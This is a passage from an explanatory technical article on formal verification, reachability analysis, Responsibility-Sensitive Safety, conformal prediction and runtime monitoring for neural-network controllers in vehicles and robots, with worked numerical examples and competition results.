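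Proving the ten properties does not show that following the network's advice avoids a collision. That requires a proof about the network together with the aircraft it steers. The properties also leave most combinations of inputs unconstrained. Property 3 only rules out "clear of conflict", so a network that turned the drone into the intruder's path would satisfy it.

### Marabou and the 2026 competition

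*Marabou 2.0* (2024) describes Marabou, the successor to Reluplex. Its developers wrote it from scratch, including their own engine for solving linear problems. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) adds a way for Marabou to reuse work between related questions. Suppose an engineer asks whether an advisory stays the same when the inputs change by up to 0.1, and then asks again for 0.05. Any combination of ReLU states that was impossible in the larger region is also impossible in the smaller one, so Marabou can store these combinations while answering the first question and skip them in the second.

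Marabou was not among the 13 tools in the 2026 international competition, the best available comparison of verifiers. The organisers run every tool themselves on hardware of equal cost. Eleven teams took part, up from eight in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports the results.

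The winner, α,β-CROWN, comes from a team led at the University of Illinois. It bounds ReLUs with straight lines, as in the two-unit example, and adjusts the lines' slopes to tighten the bounds. When the bounds are still too loose, it splits the problem into cases and processes many of them in parallel on a graphics processor. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, in second place, solved 92%. Its developers at Stony Brook University had the AI coding tool Claude Code write it over two months.

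The 94% flatters the field a little. Almost a third of the problems came from one set of small text classifiers, which both leading tools solved completely. Without that set, the winner's share is 91%. The teams also propose many of the problems themselves, and the winning team proposed seven of the 24 sets in the main track. The results vary widely between sets:

| Problem set | Parameters per network | Problems | Proofs by α,β-CROWN | Counterexamples by α,β-CROWN |
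|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Tiny ImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 |
| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 |

Three tools have since solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems, including those on which Reluplex had timed out, with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. Graphics processors account for only part of this improvement.

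Size alone is a poor guide to how hard a network's properties are to prove. The winner proved all 18 properties of a network with 138 million parameters, some of which allow only a single pixel to change. It proved only 123 of the 200 properties of the transformers, which are about 2,000 times smaller but contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLUs.

The traffic sign problems are the closest to driving, and the results are discouraging. There were 45 problems, made from nine photographs of German road signs, each with five limits on how much the pixels could change. α,β-CROWN found changes that fooled the classifier in 36 of them, and no tool proved that a classifier was safe in any of the others. These networks restrict their weights to +1 and −1 to save computing power, so ordinary networks may do better. On a simplified version of the object detector YOLO, the winner proved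 66 of 72 properties, each stating that the detector would still find a given object after small changes to the image.

### When the verifier is wrong

A verifier is itself a complicated program, and several in the competition gave wrong answers. The winner had one result marked as incorrect, nnenum had 58, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94. Agate, an early prototype, had 955, many of them because a last-minute bug corrupted its counterexamples.

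Other errors may have gone unnoticed. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but the organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so they accept a claimed proof as correct unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. SobolBox, which samples inputs and looks for the extremes of the output, received credit for 204 "proofs" in this way, although its own developer calls such results unsound. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, compared with 123 for the winner. Some of ACT's proofs may be false, since ten of its results on other sets were marked as incorrect. A false proof on the transformer set would probably go unnoticed, because its designers had removed the problems for which they found counterexamples.

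Some of the competition's problem sets address this. In one, the designers hid counterexamples that ordinary searches are unlikely to find. Another consists of networks built from logic puzzles with known answers. Ladner and colleagues plan to use known answers in the scoring.

Rounding is a subtler source of error, because a proof usually concerns a network that computes with exact real numbers, while a computer rounds after every operation. When the VNN-COMP organisers prepared the 2025 results, they found inputs that violated a property on one machine but not on another. Reluplex also rounded its calculations, because exact arithmetic would have been at least ten times slower. It checked the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and rebuilt its equations if the error exceeded one in a million, but Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee soundness.

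The best way to address these problems is to make the verifier write down its proof, so that a much simpler program can check it. For the claim that $y$ can't reach 1.5 in the two-unit network, the proof is a tree with two branches. The branch where $x$ is zero or more lists $y = x$, $x \le 1$ and $y \ge 1.5$, which together imply the contradiction $1 \ge 1.5$. The other branch ends in a similar contradiction. The checker only has to confirm that the branches cover every case and that the arithmetic is right, so nobody has to trust the code that found the proof. This seems especially valuable now that an AI system can write a leading verifier in two months.

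A version of Marabou produces such proofs. Their length can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, according to *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025). *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) presents ways to shorten the proofs, which saves memory and checking time. The competition doesn't require proofs yet, but Ladner and colleagues describe requiring them as a long-term goal.

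Even a checked proof may not hold on the car's chip, because the proof assumes exact arithmetic and the chip rounds numbers. Engineers can allow for this by proving a slightly stricter limit than they need, such as 1.4 instead of 1.5, if they can bound the rounding error.

### What a formula can say about a photograph

Proofs also become harder as the region of inputs grows. Katz and colleagues took five input points for one ACAS Xu network and checked whether small changes to the inputs could alter the advisory. For one point, the proof took 6 seconds when each input could change by up to 0.01, and four hours when the limit was 0.1.

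For images, the regions are often tiny. One set of properties in the competition covers indoor movements of a robot's camera as small as a hundredth of a millimetre, though the camera shakes far more than that whenever the robot drives. The winner proved 93 of the set's 100 properties.

Engineers can train a network so that proofs succeed more often, but this usually makes it less accurate. Two networks of the same design in the competition learned to classify small photographs into ten categories. The first, trained to withstand changes of up to 2/255 of the brightness range in every pixel, classified 84% of the ordinary test images correctly. For 66% of the images, α,β-CROWN could also prove that no such change would alter the correct answer. The second, trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255, classified 57% correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that changes of that size would not alter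 the correct answer for 35%. A pedestrian detector that classified only 57% of ordinary images correctly would be useless.

Faster verifiers and better training may improve these figures, but engineers would still have to state the requirement mathematically. For ACAS Xu, a few limits on distances, angles and speeds describe "an intruder straight ahead" exactly. The crosswalk car's detector must respond whenever the camera image contains a pedestrian, but the image consists of thousands or millions of pixel values, and nobody can write down which combinations show a pedestrian. A formula that could do this would itself be a perfect pedestrian detector, so the engineers wouldn't need the network.

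They can instead take a photograph that a person has labelled and prove that the detector still finds the pedestrian after small changes to the pixels. This rules out some strange failures, but it covers only images that are nearly identical to that photograph. If the pedestrian takes one step to the side or puts on a dark coat, many pixels change by far more than 8/255, and the proof no longer applies. They can also describe the scene by a few quantities, such as the pedestrian's position and the light, and have a generative model turn them into images, but then the proof covers only the images that the model can produce.

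## Computing every state a system can reach

A controller, such as an ACAS Xu network, runs in a loop with its vehicle. The controller reads the state and issues a command, the vehicle moves, and the controller reads the new state. Reachability analysis covers the whole loop by computing the reachable set, which is every state the system can reach from given starting states under given disturbances, and checking whether any of those states is a failure.

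### Moving a set forward in time

Suppose a car in slow traffic tries to stay 3 metres behind the car ahead. Let $e$ be the number of metres by which it is too close, and $w$ the speed at which it is closing in, in metres per second. The controller measures $e$ once a second, and a second later the closing speed has changed to $-e/2$:

$$e_{k+1} = e_k + w_k \qquad\qquad w_{k+1} = -0.5\,e_k$$

At the start, $e$ and $w$ can each be anywhere between −1 and 1. The cars collide if $e$ reaches 3.

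The simplest method keeps one range for each quantity, so the set is a box. After one second, $e$ lies between −2 and 2, and $w$ between −0.5 and 0.5. After two seconds the limits are 2.5 and 1. After three they are 3.5 and 1.25, and the box contains collisions.

In fact, this car never collides. An error of 2 metres after one second requires $e = 1$ and $w = 1$ at the start, and by then the car is already dropping back at 0.5 metres per second. The box ignores this link between error and speed, so it includes states in which the car is 2 metres too close and still closing in. Interval arithmetic had the same weakness with the two ReLUs.

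A zonotope keeps the connection. It consists of a centre (here zero) and a list of arrows, called generators. It contains every point you can reach from the centre by scaling each arrow by a number between −1 and 1 and adding the results. To move the set forward, the software applies the two equations to each arrow. The largest possible error is the sum of the absolute values of the arrows' first entries.

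| Time | Box: largest error | Zonotope: generators $(e, w)$ | Zonotope: largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 m | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1 m |
| 1 s | 2 m | (1, −0.5) and (1, 0) | 2 m |
| 2 s | 2.5 m | (0.5, −0.5) and (1, −0.5) | 1.5 m |
| 3 s | 3.5 m | (0, −0.25) and (0.5, −0.5) | 0.5 m |

After four seconds, both limits are down to 0.25. Every possible state is back inside the starting box, so the same bounds apply to every later four-second period. The car therefore always stays at least 1 metre from the one ahead.

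Each disturbance adds an arrow, or generator, to the set. If the closing speed can be off by 0.1 metres per second at each correction, the set gains an arrow (0, 0.1) every second, and the largest error after three seconds rises from 0.5 to 0.7 metres. The number of arrows keeps growing, so the software has to merge some of them from time to time, which makes the set slightly too large.

Splitting the two starting ranges also helps. If the engineers cut each into ten parts and follow the resulting 100 small boxes separately, the largest error after three seconds is 0.8 metres instead of 3.5. With five quantities instead of two, the same split would produce 100,000 boxes.

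The box in this example is an over-approximation, a set that is guaranteed to contain every state the system can reach and may contain others. If it doesn't overlap the unsafe region, the engineers have proved that the system can't enter that region. If it does overlap, the result is inconclusive, because the overlap may consist entirely of states the system can't reach. The engineers then have to compute a tighter set or find a real failure by simulation. Lecture slides from the French laboratory Verimag show an inconclusive case in which the computed sets for two aircraft joining up in flight overlap under the label "Possible collision!"

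If the controller is a neural network, the software first bounds the network's commands over the current set of states, as in verifying a network alone, and then applies the vehicle's equations. Real vehicles don't follow linear equations, so the software also adds a margin at each step for the equations' curvature. Toolboxes such as CORA handle both neural networks and nonlinear equations, but the margins add up, so proofs over long periods are much harder than proofs over a second or two.

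### Backward from the collision

Backward reachability starts from a failure and finds the states from which the system can no longer avoid it. A car at 20 metres per second that brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs $20^2/(2 \times 5) = 40$ metres to stop. If a stationary obstacle blocks the road 39 metres ahead and the car can only brake, a collision is certain. If the car starts braking half a second late, it travels another 10 metres before it slows down, so it needs 50 metres to stop. With the obstacle 45 metres ahead, the delayed car hits it at about 7 metres per second.

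Forward sets are hard to use when other people are involved. A driver in the next lane who can accelerate sideways at 3 metres per second squared could be 13.5 metres to either side within three seconds, or nearly four lanes. A car that had to avoid this whole set could hardly drive on a motorway. Leung, Schmerling and colleagues (2020) point out in *On Infusing Reachability-Based Safety Assurance within Planning Frameworks for Human-Robot Vehicle Interactions* that avoiding the whole set ignores the car's ability to react once it sees what the other driver does. The backward set accounts for this ability because it contains only the states from which no reaction would be enough.

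### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The braking calculation extends to two moving cars. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, made it the basis of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules from the company Mobileye. They assume that the front car suddenly brakes as hard as $a_{\text{max,brake}}$. The rear car may still be accelerating at up to $a_{\text{max,accel}}$ during its response time $\rho$, and then brakes at $a_{\text{min,brake}}$ or more. For speeds $v_r$ (rear) and $v_f$ (front), the minimum safe distance is

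$$d_{\min} = \left[v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a_{\text{max,accel}}\,\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + \rho\, a_{\text{max,accel}})^2}{2a_{\text{min,brake}}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2a_{\text{max,brake}}}\right]_+$$

where the plus sign means that a negative result counts as zero. The first three terms are the distance the rear car needs to stop, and the last is the distance the front car covers while stopping.

For example, two cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, and the response time is half a second. The limits are 2 metres per second squared for acceleration, 5 for the rear car's braking and 8 for the front car's. The rear car needs 54.4 metres to stop and the front car needs 25, so the safe distance is about 29 metres.

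A situation becomes dangerous when the distance falls below this minimum. The rear car must then brake, after its response time, until the distance is safe again or it has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a rear car which does this never hits the front car. When the situation becomes dangerous, the distance is still just enough for the worst case, so the rear car avoids a collision until the distance is safe again, and the same argument applies the next time. The car can also check each neighbour separately and obey the strictest of the resulting limits, which keeps the calculation short in heavy traffic.

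The full model has similar definitions for cutting in recklessly, right of way and places with limited visibility. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives a machine-checked version of the proof for motion along the lane, using the theorem prover KeYmaera X. The proof also applies to code generated from the model, so a mistake in the algebra is unlikely, and the objections concern the assumptions.

The 29-metre safe distance assumes that the front car brakes at no more than 8 metres per second squared. Assuming a limit of 6 would shorten the distance to 21 metres, but if the front car then braked at 8, the rear car would hit it at about 9 metres per second after it had stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that the proof fails in such a case. A higher assumed limit makes the proof hold more often but requires longer gaps, and with no limit the car would have to treat all traffic ahead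 as stationary. They want regulators to choose the values, including separate ones for wet or icy roads. That seems reasonable because the choice trades safety against traffic flow, but the car would still have to recognise the ice. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the model's logical foundations, cites later attempts to calibrate the values on recorded driving and to allow for errors in perception.

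Other drivers can also cause a crash that the car can't avoid. If a car on a motorway is surrounded by others and one swerves into it, no manoeuvre will protect it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reply that absolute safety would mean "staying in the parking lot", and that nobody would crash if all road users kept to the assumptions and responded properly. The first point is hard to dispute, but the second is of limited comfort because human drivers won't do this.

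The most serious objection to RSS is that it guarantees a car won't be at fault, while injured people care about harm. A car that often brakes sharply may be hit from behind many times without ever being responsible. RSS partly addresses this by requiring a car to avoid any accident it can without causing another. The line between assertive and aggressive driving also depends on what a society accepts, as *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) argues, so the proof can't determine where to draw it. An RSS proof is good evidence that the car won't cause certain kinds of crash, but it doesn't provide a crash rate.

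### A game against the worst disturbance

A short formula is enough for two cars that only brake and accelerate in a lane. When both can also steer, a computer has to compute the backward set numerically. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, explained in the tutorial *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017), treats the problem as a game. The controller chooses commands $u$ to keep the system safe, and an opponent chooses disturbances $d$ to make it fail. The opponent sees each command before it responds. Wind doesn't react to commands, but a gust could happen to be the worst one for the chosen command, and the guarantee has to cover it.

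Let $\ell(x)$ be the safety margin in state $x$, such as the distance to an obstacle, with zero or less meaning failure. The value $V(x,k)$ is the smallest margin that will occur from step $k$ to the end if both sides play as well as they can. It satisfies

$$V(x,k) = \min\left\{\ell(x),\; \max_{u}\,\min_{d}\, V\big(f(x,u,d),\,k+1\big)\right\}$$

where $f$ gives the next state. In words, the value now is the smaller of the present margin and the best value that the controller can secure one step later against the worst disturbance. At the last step the value is just the margin, so the computer starts there and works backwards. The states with $V \le 0$ form the backward reachable set.

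In continuous time, with $f$ now giving the rate of change of the state, the same rule becomes a differential equation:

$$\min\left\{\frac{\partial V}{\partial t} + \max_{u}\,\min_{d}\,\nabla V\cdot f(x,u,d),\;\; \ell(x) - V\right\} = 0$$

The value is never greater than the current margin. Where it is smaller, it stays constant as long as both sides play optimally.

For the car that brakes without delay for a stationary obstacle at distance $s$, the solution, given enough time to stop, is $V = s - v^2/(2 \times 5)$, the distance left when the car has stopped. At 45 metres and 20 metres per second, $V$ is 5 metres. Full braking keeps it at 5, and gentler braking lowers it. If the disturbance is a slippery surface that can remove up to a fifth of the braking force, the deceleration in the formula drops from 5 to 4 metres per second squared, and the car needs 50 metres to stop instead of 40.

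For most systems the solution has no explicit formula, so the software stores $V$ on a grid of states. With 100 points per quantity, two quantities need 10,000 points and seven need $10^{14}$. Leung and colleagues call the computation notoriously demanding beyond five quantities.

### Two cars swapping lanes

Leung and colleagues, most of them in Marco Pavone's and Christian Gerdes's groups at Stanford, tested such a value function on a real car. Two cars start side by side and have to swap lanes within a short distance, as they might near a motorway exit. Describing the two cars' motion takes seven quantities, including relative position and heading, so the researchers used a coarse grid of about 10 million points. Computing the value function took about 70 hours on a desktop processor. At the same speed, a grid with 100 points per quantity would take almost 80,000 years.

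The car only has to look the values up while driving. A planner predicts what the human driver will do and updates the desired path about three times a second. A controller follows that path, recomputing steering and drive force 100 times a second. When the value falls to 0.05 metres or less, the controller considers only commands that keep it from falling further, whatever the human does, and picks the one that stays closest to the plan. Earlier designs instead switched to the most evasive manoeuvre.

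The researchers tested this on X1, a full-size experimental car, at about 8 metres per second. A person drove a virtual opponent with a joystick and sometimes swerved carelessly into X1's path. The constrained controller was almost as safe as the switching one, measured by how far and how long the value fell below zero. It also accelerated and braked nearly as gently as a controller with no safety constraint. The switching controller often swerved well out of its lane. In a simulated comparison, a simpler controller assumed the other car would keep its speed and heading, and it collided when that car curved towards it.

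But the value still fell below zero with both of the controllers meant to prevent this, reaching about −0.3 metres in one run, so a hostile driver could have forced a collision. Leung and colleagues traced the problem mainly to the steering. In the model, the car could turn its wheels instantly, but X1 needs about two seconds to go from full left to full right. Reacting early enough to allow for the slow steering would have required a buffer so large that the cars could not swap lanes. The model also made the human's car too agile, so X1 sometimes swerved away from a driver who was staying in her lane. Adding the missing quantities to the model would fix both errors but make the grid too large.

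### Barrier functions

A barrier function $h$ is a simpler way to keep a system inside a safe set. It is positive inside the set and zero on its boundary, and the controller has to choose commands that satisfy

$$h(x_{k+1}) \ge (1 - \gamma\,\Delta t)\,h(x_k)$$

where $\Delta t$ is the time step and $\gamma$ sets how quickly the margin may shrink. With $\gamma = 3$ per second and steps of 0.05 seconds, a margin of 2 metres may fall to 1.7 metres in one step and to about 1.45 in the next. It can approach zero but never cross it. The limit tightens gradually, whereas Leung's constraint has no effect until the car is almost at the boundary.

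The condition is useless if no available command can satisfy it. Distance to the obstacle is a bad barrier function because a car 10 metres away, moving at 20 metres per second, has a positive margin but can't stop in time. The value function $s - v^2/10$ works because full braking always keeps it from falling. Finding a valid barrier function can therefore be as hard as solving the Hamilton-Jacobi equation, although engineers can sometimes guess one for a simple system.

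### Learning the value function

Somil Bansal, who wrote the tutorial with colleagues at Berkeley and now runs a laboratory at Stanford, replaces the grid with a neural network, so the memory required no longer grows exponentially with the number of quantities. His method *DeepReach* (2020) trains the network on random states and times and penalises it wherever its output violates the differential equation. However, Feng, Qiu and Bansal found in *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* (2025) that a network can nearly satisfy the equation and still give values far from correct.

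Feng and colleagues address this by also giving the network approximate answers. For a given state, the program tries many random command sequences, keeps the one whose smallest margin is largest, tries variations on it, and records the result. The network then has to match these results as well as the equation. Because the search may miss the best sequence, the recorded values can understate a state's safety but not overstate it, apart from errors in simulating the motion. Feng and colleagues report more accurate and stable results on systems that include a quadrotor drone whose state is described by 13 quantities. This version has no opponent in the game.

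The group's next method includes an opponent again and avoids using the slopes of the value function, which networks often get wrong. In many vehicle models the best command is always an extreme one, such as full left or full right. Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, therefore simulate both extremes for one step and compare the values. They train backwards from the final time in short windows, freezing each window before moving to the next earlier one. The method handled benchmark problems with up to 80 quantities, though the 80-quantity problem is an abstract test and no vehicle in these studies has nearly as many. Its safety filter also worked on a small radio-controlled car. *Implicit DeepReach Without Implicit Differentiation* (2026) extends the original approach to systems where no formula gives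 the best command.

The most realistic test so far is on a full-size car near the limit of its tyres' grip. *Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering* (Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues, 2026), a project with the Toyota Research Institute, trains one network for many tracks and friction levels. The network's inputs are the shape of the track for the next 254 metres, the friction, the strength of the disturbance, and seven quantities about the car. While the car drives, the filter compares 129 possible commands and, among those that satisfy the barrier condition, applies the one closest to the driver's request. If none satisfies it, a learned recovery manoeuvre takes over.

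In simulation, the filter kept the car within the boundaries on 11 held-out tracks at every friction level tested. Networks trained specifically for each of those tracks were hardly better, and their average speeds were within 0.09 metres per second of the filter's. On a real test area, a professional driver deliberately approached the boundary, and an automatic racing controller drove laps. The car stayed within the boundary in every session, with accelerations of up to about 0.99 g.

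None of this proves that a system is safe. A grid computation has numerical errors that engineers can reduce with a finer grid, but a trained network can label an unsafe state as safe without warning. Sahin and colleagues acknowledge this risk and call their safe set uncertified. *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (2023) describes statistical tests that can correct a learned set so that it holds with a stated probability. Such guarantees usually cover one fixed vehicle model and safety requirement, while Sahin and colleagues' network covers a continuous range of both.

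"Inside" also refers to the car's centre of gravity, so a run can count as safe even if a wheel crosses the line. The filter also needs the friction coefficient as an input. At 20 metres per second, a car on a dry road with a coefficient of 0.8 can stop in about 25 metres. On a wet road with a coefficient of 0.4, it needs 51 metres. A filter still set to 0.8 will then classify many states as safe when the car can no longer stop in time.

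## Monitoring and fallback during operation

No test before release can ensure that a safety filter's friction setting will match the road on a given day. Neural networks pose a similar problem because they will receive out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs unlike their training data. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022), a position paper from Pavone's Autonomous Systems Lab, describes two ways this happens. Conditions may change as a whole, for example when a delivery drone flies at night with a vision system trained on daytime images. Even if conditions stay the same, a single input may be so rare that the training data hardly covered it.

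Sinha and colleagues argue that engineers should judge unfamiliar inputs by their effect on the whole robot. If a drone's detector misses an unfamiliar bird far away, the error has little effect, but missing a nearby tree may cause a crash. Errors also persist during a trip. Training mixes images from many trips in all kinds of weather, but a car usually meets only one kind on a single trip, so a detector that is weak in snow may be wrong the whole way. Nobody can list in advance everything that affects the neural networks, so Sinha and colleagues see monitoring during operation as a core part of safety.

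### What a monitor can check

A runtime monitor can look for unfamiliar inputs, a coming failure, or the violation of a requirement.

The monitor detects unfamiliar inputs by measuring how much the current camera image differs from the training images. One common tool is an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct images but reconstructs unfamiliar ones badly. However, the system may still handle an unfamiliar input well. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024), a Stanford study, tested three monitors that compare what a robot observes with familiar observations. In simulation, two robots had to close boxes of unfamiliar sizes, and they succeeded in 41% of the runs. All three monitors raised an alarm in every run, so their alarms could not be used to predict which runs would fail.

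A monitor can predict failure by forecasting what will happen next. In the crosswalk example, it could simulate the pedestrian's next few steps and raise an alarm if she is about to come within 2 metres of the car. This monitor ignores unfamiliar situations that are harmless, but it is only as reliable as its forecast.

The monitor detects a violation by evaluating the requirement, such as a formula in signal temporal logic, on live sensor readings. The program is short and easy to trust. However, when the robustness of "always stay 2 metres away" becomes negative, the car is already too close, so engineers set the alarm at a positive margin. The formula also relies on the car's own perception. If the detector misses a pedestrian, there is no distance to check and the monitor raises no alarm.

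### Switching while recovery is still possible

In a runtime assurance architecture, a complex controller drives the car until a monitor raises an alarm. A switch then gives control to a simpler, trusted controller with a narrow task, such as braking to a stop. The complex controller may be a neural network that nobody can verify. Engineers need to verify only the monitor, the switch and the trusted controller, as long as the switch acts early enough for the trusted controller to keep the car safe.

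Let $\Delta$ be the longest time between a check that finds no problem and when the trusted controller takes effect. Because the complex controller might do anything during this time, every state that the vehicle could reach within $\Delta$ must lie in the recoverable set, the states from which the trusted controller can still prevent a failure. If any reachable state lies outside this set, the switch must give control to the trusted controller immediately.

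For a car at speed $v$ that can accelerate at up to $a$ and brakes at $b$, the distance $s$ to a stationary pedestrian must satisfy

$$s \ge v\Delta + \tfrac{1}{2}a\Delta^2 + \frac{(v+a\Delta)^2}{2b}$$

The right-hand side equals the first three terms of the RSS safe distance, with the monitor's delay as the response time. Suppose the crosswalk car travels at 12 metres per second. The monitor checks ten times a second and the brakes need another 0.3 seconds to take effect, so $\Delta$ is 0.4 seconds. With acceleration of up to 2 metres per second squared and braking at 6, the switch has to act when the car is at least 18.6 metres from the pedestrian. If it waits until the car is 12 metres away, the distance needed for braking alone, the car may hit the pedestrian at about 9 metres per second.

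Engineers could reduce false alarms by requiring three alarms in a row. That would add 0.2 seconds to the delay and raise the distance to 22.1 metres, so the car would have to react to pedestrians further away, and some of those reactions would also be unnecessary.

### Conformal prediction

Most monitors produce a score and trigger an alarm when it exceeds a threshold. Conformal prediction is a way to choose that threshold from a modest amount of data. The "split" version uses one part of the data to train the model and another to set the threshold.

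Suppose a network predicts the pedestrian's distance, and the score is the size of its error. The engineers measure this error in 99 cases that they did not use for training, and sort the 99 scores. Then a new case arrives. They assume that the 100 cases are exchangeable, which means that every order of them is equally likely. The new score is therefore equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, if there are no ties. It has a 95% chance of being among the 95 smallest, and in that event it lies below the 95th smallest calibration score. That score is the threshold for a 5% error rate. With $n$ calibration scores and an error rate $\varepsilon$, the rule is

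$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\varepsilon) \rceil, \qquad P\big(s_{\text{new}} \le s_{(k)}\big) \ge 1-\varepsilon$$

where $s_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th smallest calibration score and the half-brackets mean rounding up. If the 95th smallest error is 0.8 metres, the true distance will lie within 0.8 metres of the prediction at least 95% of the time. The argument needs no bell curve and no assumption that the network is any good. A bad network simply leads to a larger threshold. At least 19 scores are necessary for a 5% error rate, because with 18 the rule asks for the 19th smallest.

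The 5% is an average over new cases and over possible calibration sets. One set of 99 cases may give a threshold with a true error rate of 3%, and another set a threshold with 7%. The guarantee also doesn't hold for each situation separately. If it rains in a tenth of the cases, the error rate could be 2% in dry weather and 32% in rain, which averages to 5%. In a city where it rains half the time, the same threshold would give an error rate of 17%. The guarantee does not apply there because the cases are not exchangeable with the calibration data.

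### Bounding missed alarms

Luo, Zhao and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, use the method in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (2021) to limit how often a warning system fails to warn of a dangerous situation. They calibrate the system only on dangerous cases. Suppose engineers have recorded 49 situations in which another car came too close, along with the distance a prediction program had forecast in each. They set the system to warn the driver whenever a new forecast is no greater than the 48th smallest of these. By the ranking argument, the probability that the system misses a new dangerous situation is 2 in 50, or 4%.

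Luo and colleagues tested this on recorded driving from two public collections, nuScenes (952 scenes of 20 seconds each from Boston and Singapore) and one from Lyft (about 16,000 scenes of 25 seconds each). An off-the-shelf program predicted how other road users would move. With only about 50 to 70 dangerous examples for calibration, the rate of missed alarms came within one or two percentage points of the target. On nuScenes, false alarms occurred in well under 1% of safe cases.

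They also calibrated a system to warn when a robot's grasp is going to fail. With a 5% limit on missed alarms, the system missed 5% of the failures and gave false alarms for 11% of the successful grasps. With a 10% limit, it missed 10% and gave false alarms for 4%. When they replaced the predicted chance of success with random numbers, the limit on missed alarms still held, but the system gave false alarms in 90% to 95% of safe cases. A warning system can therefore meet the guarantee without being useful.

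Luo and colleagues overstate how much their conformal method reduces the number of dangerous examples needed. They say that about 30 are enough to limit the miss rate to 5%, and that standard statistical methods need far more. The formula they use for comparison gives about 600 at 95% confidence. But 59 independent examples are enough to keep the miss rate below 5% with 95% confidence, if engineers warn whenever the forecast is no greater than the largest forecast among those examples. This threshold would cause more false alarms, but its guarantee is stronger, since the conformal limit holds only on average over calibration sets.

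A limit on the average miss rate also allows misses to occur together. Luo and colleagues point out that this matters little to one driver, who will rarely face two such situations, but matters to a company with a large fleet. They report that the miss rate varied little between 100 random divisions of the data, and take this as evidence that failures are not strongly correlated. This evidence is weak because they picked one trajectory per scene and shuffled the scenes, which removes much of the correlation a fleet would encounter when, for example, many of its vehicles drive through the same fog.

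*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes a quadcopter warning system built from only 25 unsafe flights. The lowest miss rate that $N$ failures can guarantee is $1/(N+1)$, or 3.8% for 25 flights. The method uses all 25 flights both to build the warning system and to calibrate it, whereas a conventional classifier would have to hold some back for calibration. Adding safe flights reduced false alarms without weakening the guarantee.

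### Keeping a fallback available

Unlike a system that warns a driver, a drone that loses its vision has to respond by itself, and if it simply descends it may land on a busy road. In *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023) therefore change how the drone flies before anything goes wrong.

At each time step, their planner computes a normal plan and a fallback plan that needs no camera. Both plans start with the same command, so if the alarm comes one step later, the drone can still carry out the rest of the fallback. The fallback plan must end in a recovery set, which is a set of states in which the drone can stay safe without vision, such as landed beside the road. It must reach that set in any wind within stated limits and despite any error in the estimated position up to a stated tolerance.

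In a simulated road crossing, the drone kept a landing place on the near side within reach and slowed down. It crossed only once the planner had found a way to land on the far side. A comparison drone, which looked for a landing place only after its vision failed, came down on the road. Both results assume a monitor that detects the failure immediately.

Sinha and colleagues then tested a real monitor on a simulated aircraft taxiing along a runway. A network trained on 40,000 images from clear mornings estimated the aircraft's position from camera images. Rain, snow or darkness could set in during a run, and the fallback was to brake to a stop. The monitor used an autoencoder's reconstruction error as its score, and they calibrated it on 100 runs. Because successive camera frames are not exchangeable, they took only one score per run, when the position error first exceeded the tolerance.

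In 900 test runs, the rate of missed faults stayed within the guaranteed limit at every setting tested. False alarms were close to zero even with a limit of 5%. With the limit at 10%, no aircraft left the runway. More than 80% of the runs in which the aircraft stopped would otherwise have ended in failure, and the other stops were unnecessary.

The bad weather was new to the camera network, but the monitor's calibration runs had included it. If the weather in service differs from the weather in calibration, the guaranteed limit rises by the total variation distance between the two probability distributions, a measure of how much they differ. Nobody can bound this distance tightly without further assumptions, so the method best suits changes that engineers expect and can sample, such as taking an aircraft trained on American runways to Europe.

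### Language models as monitors

An unusual combination of familiar objects can mislead a self-driving car, such as a lorry carrying traffic lights to a building site. A monitor that compares images with the training data may not flag this scene, because the data include many lorries and traffic lights.

*Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (2023), from Pavone's group, presents a method in which a language model receives a description of the objects in view and reasons step by step about which might confuse the robot. The researchers tested it on an automated driving system and on a learned policy for handling objects, and the model's explanations generally agreed with human judgement. This is encouraging, but it doesn't measure how often the model misses an anomaly.

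Speed is a problem. When Agia and colleagues sent video to GPT-4o in 2024, an answer took 14 seconds on average. The crosswalk car would travel 168 metres in that time. Newer models may answer faster, but the delay still has to fit within $\Delta$. Later work such as *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (2024) and *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (2025) aims at real-time use.

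### Watching a learned robot policy

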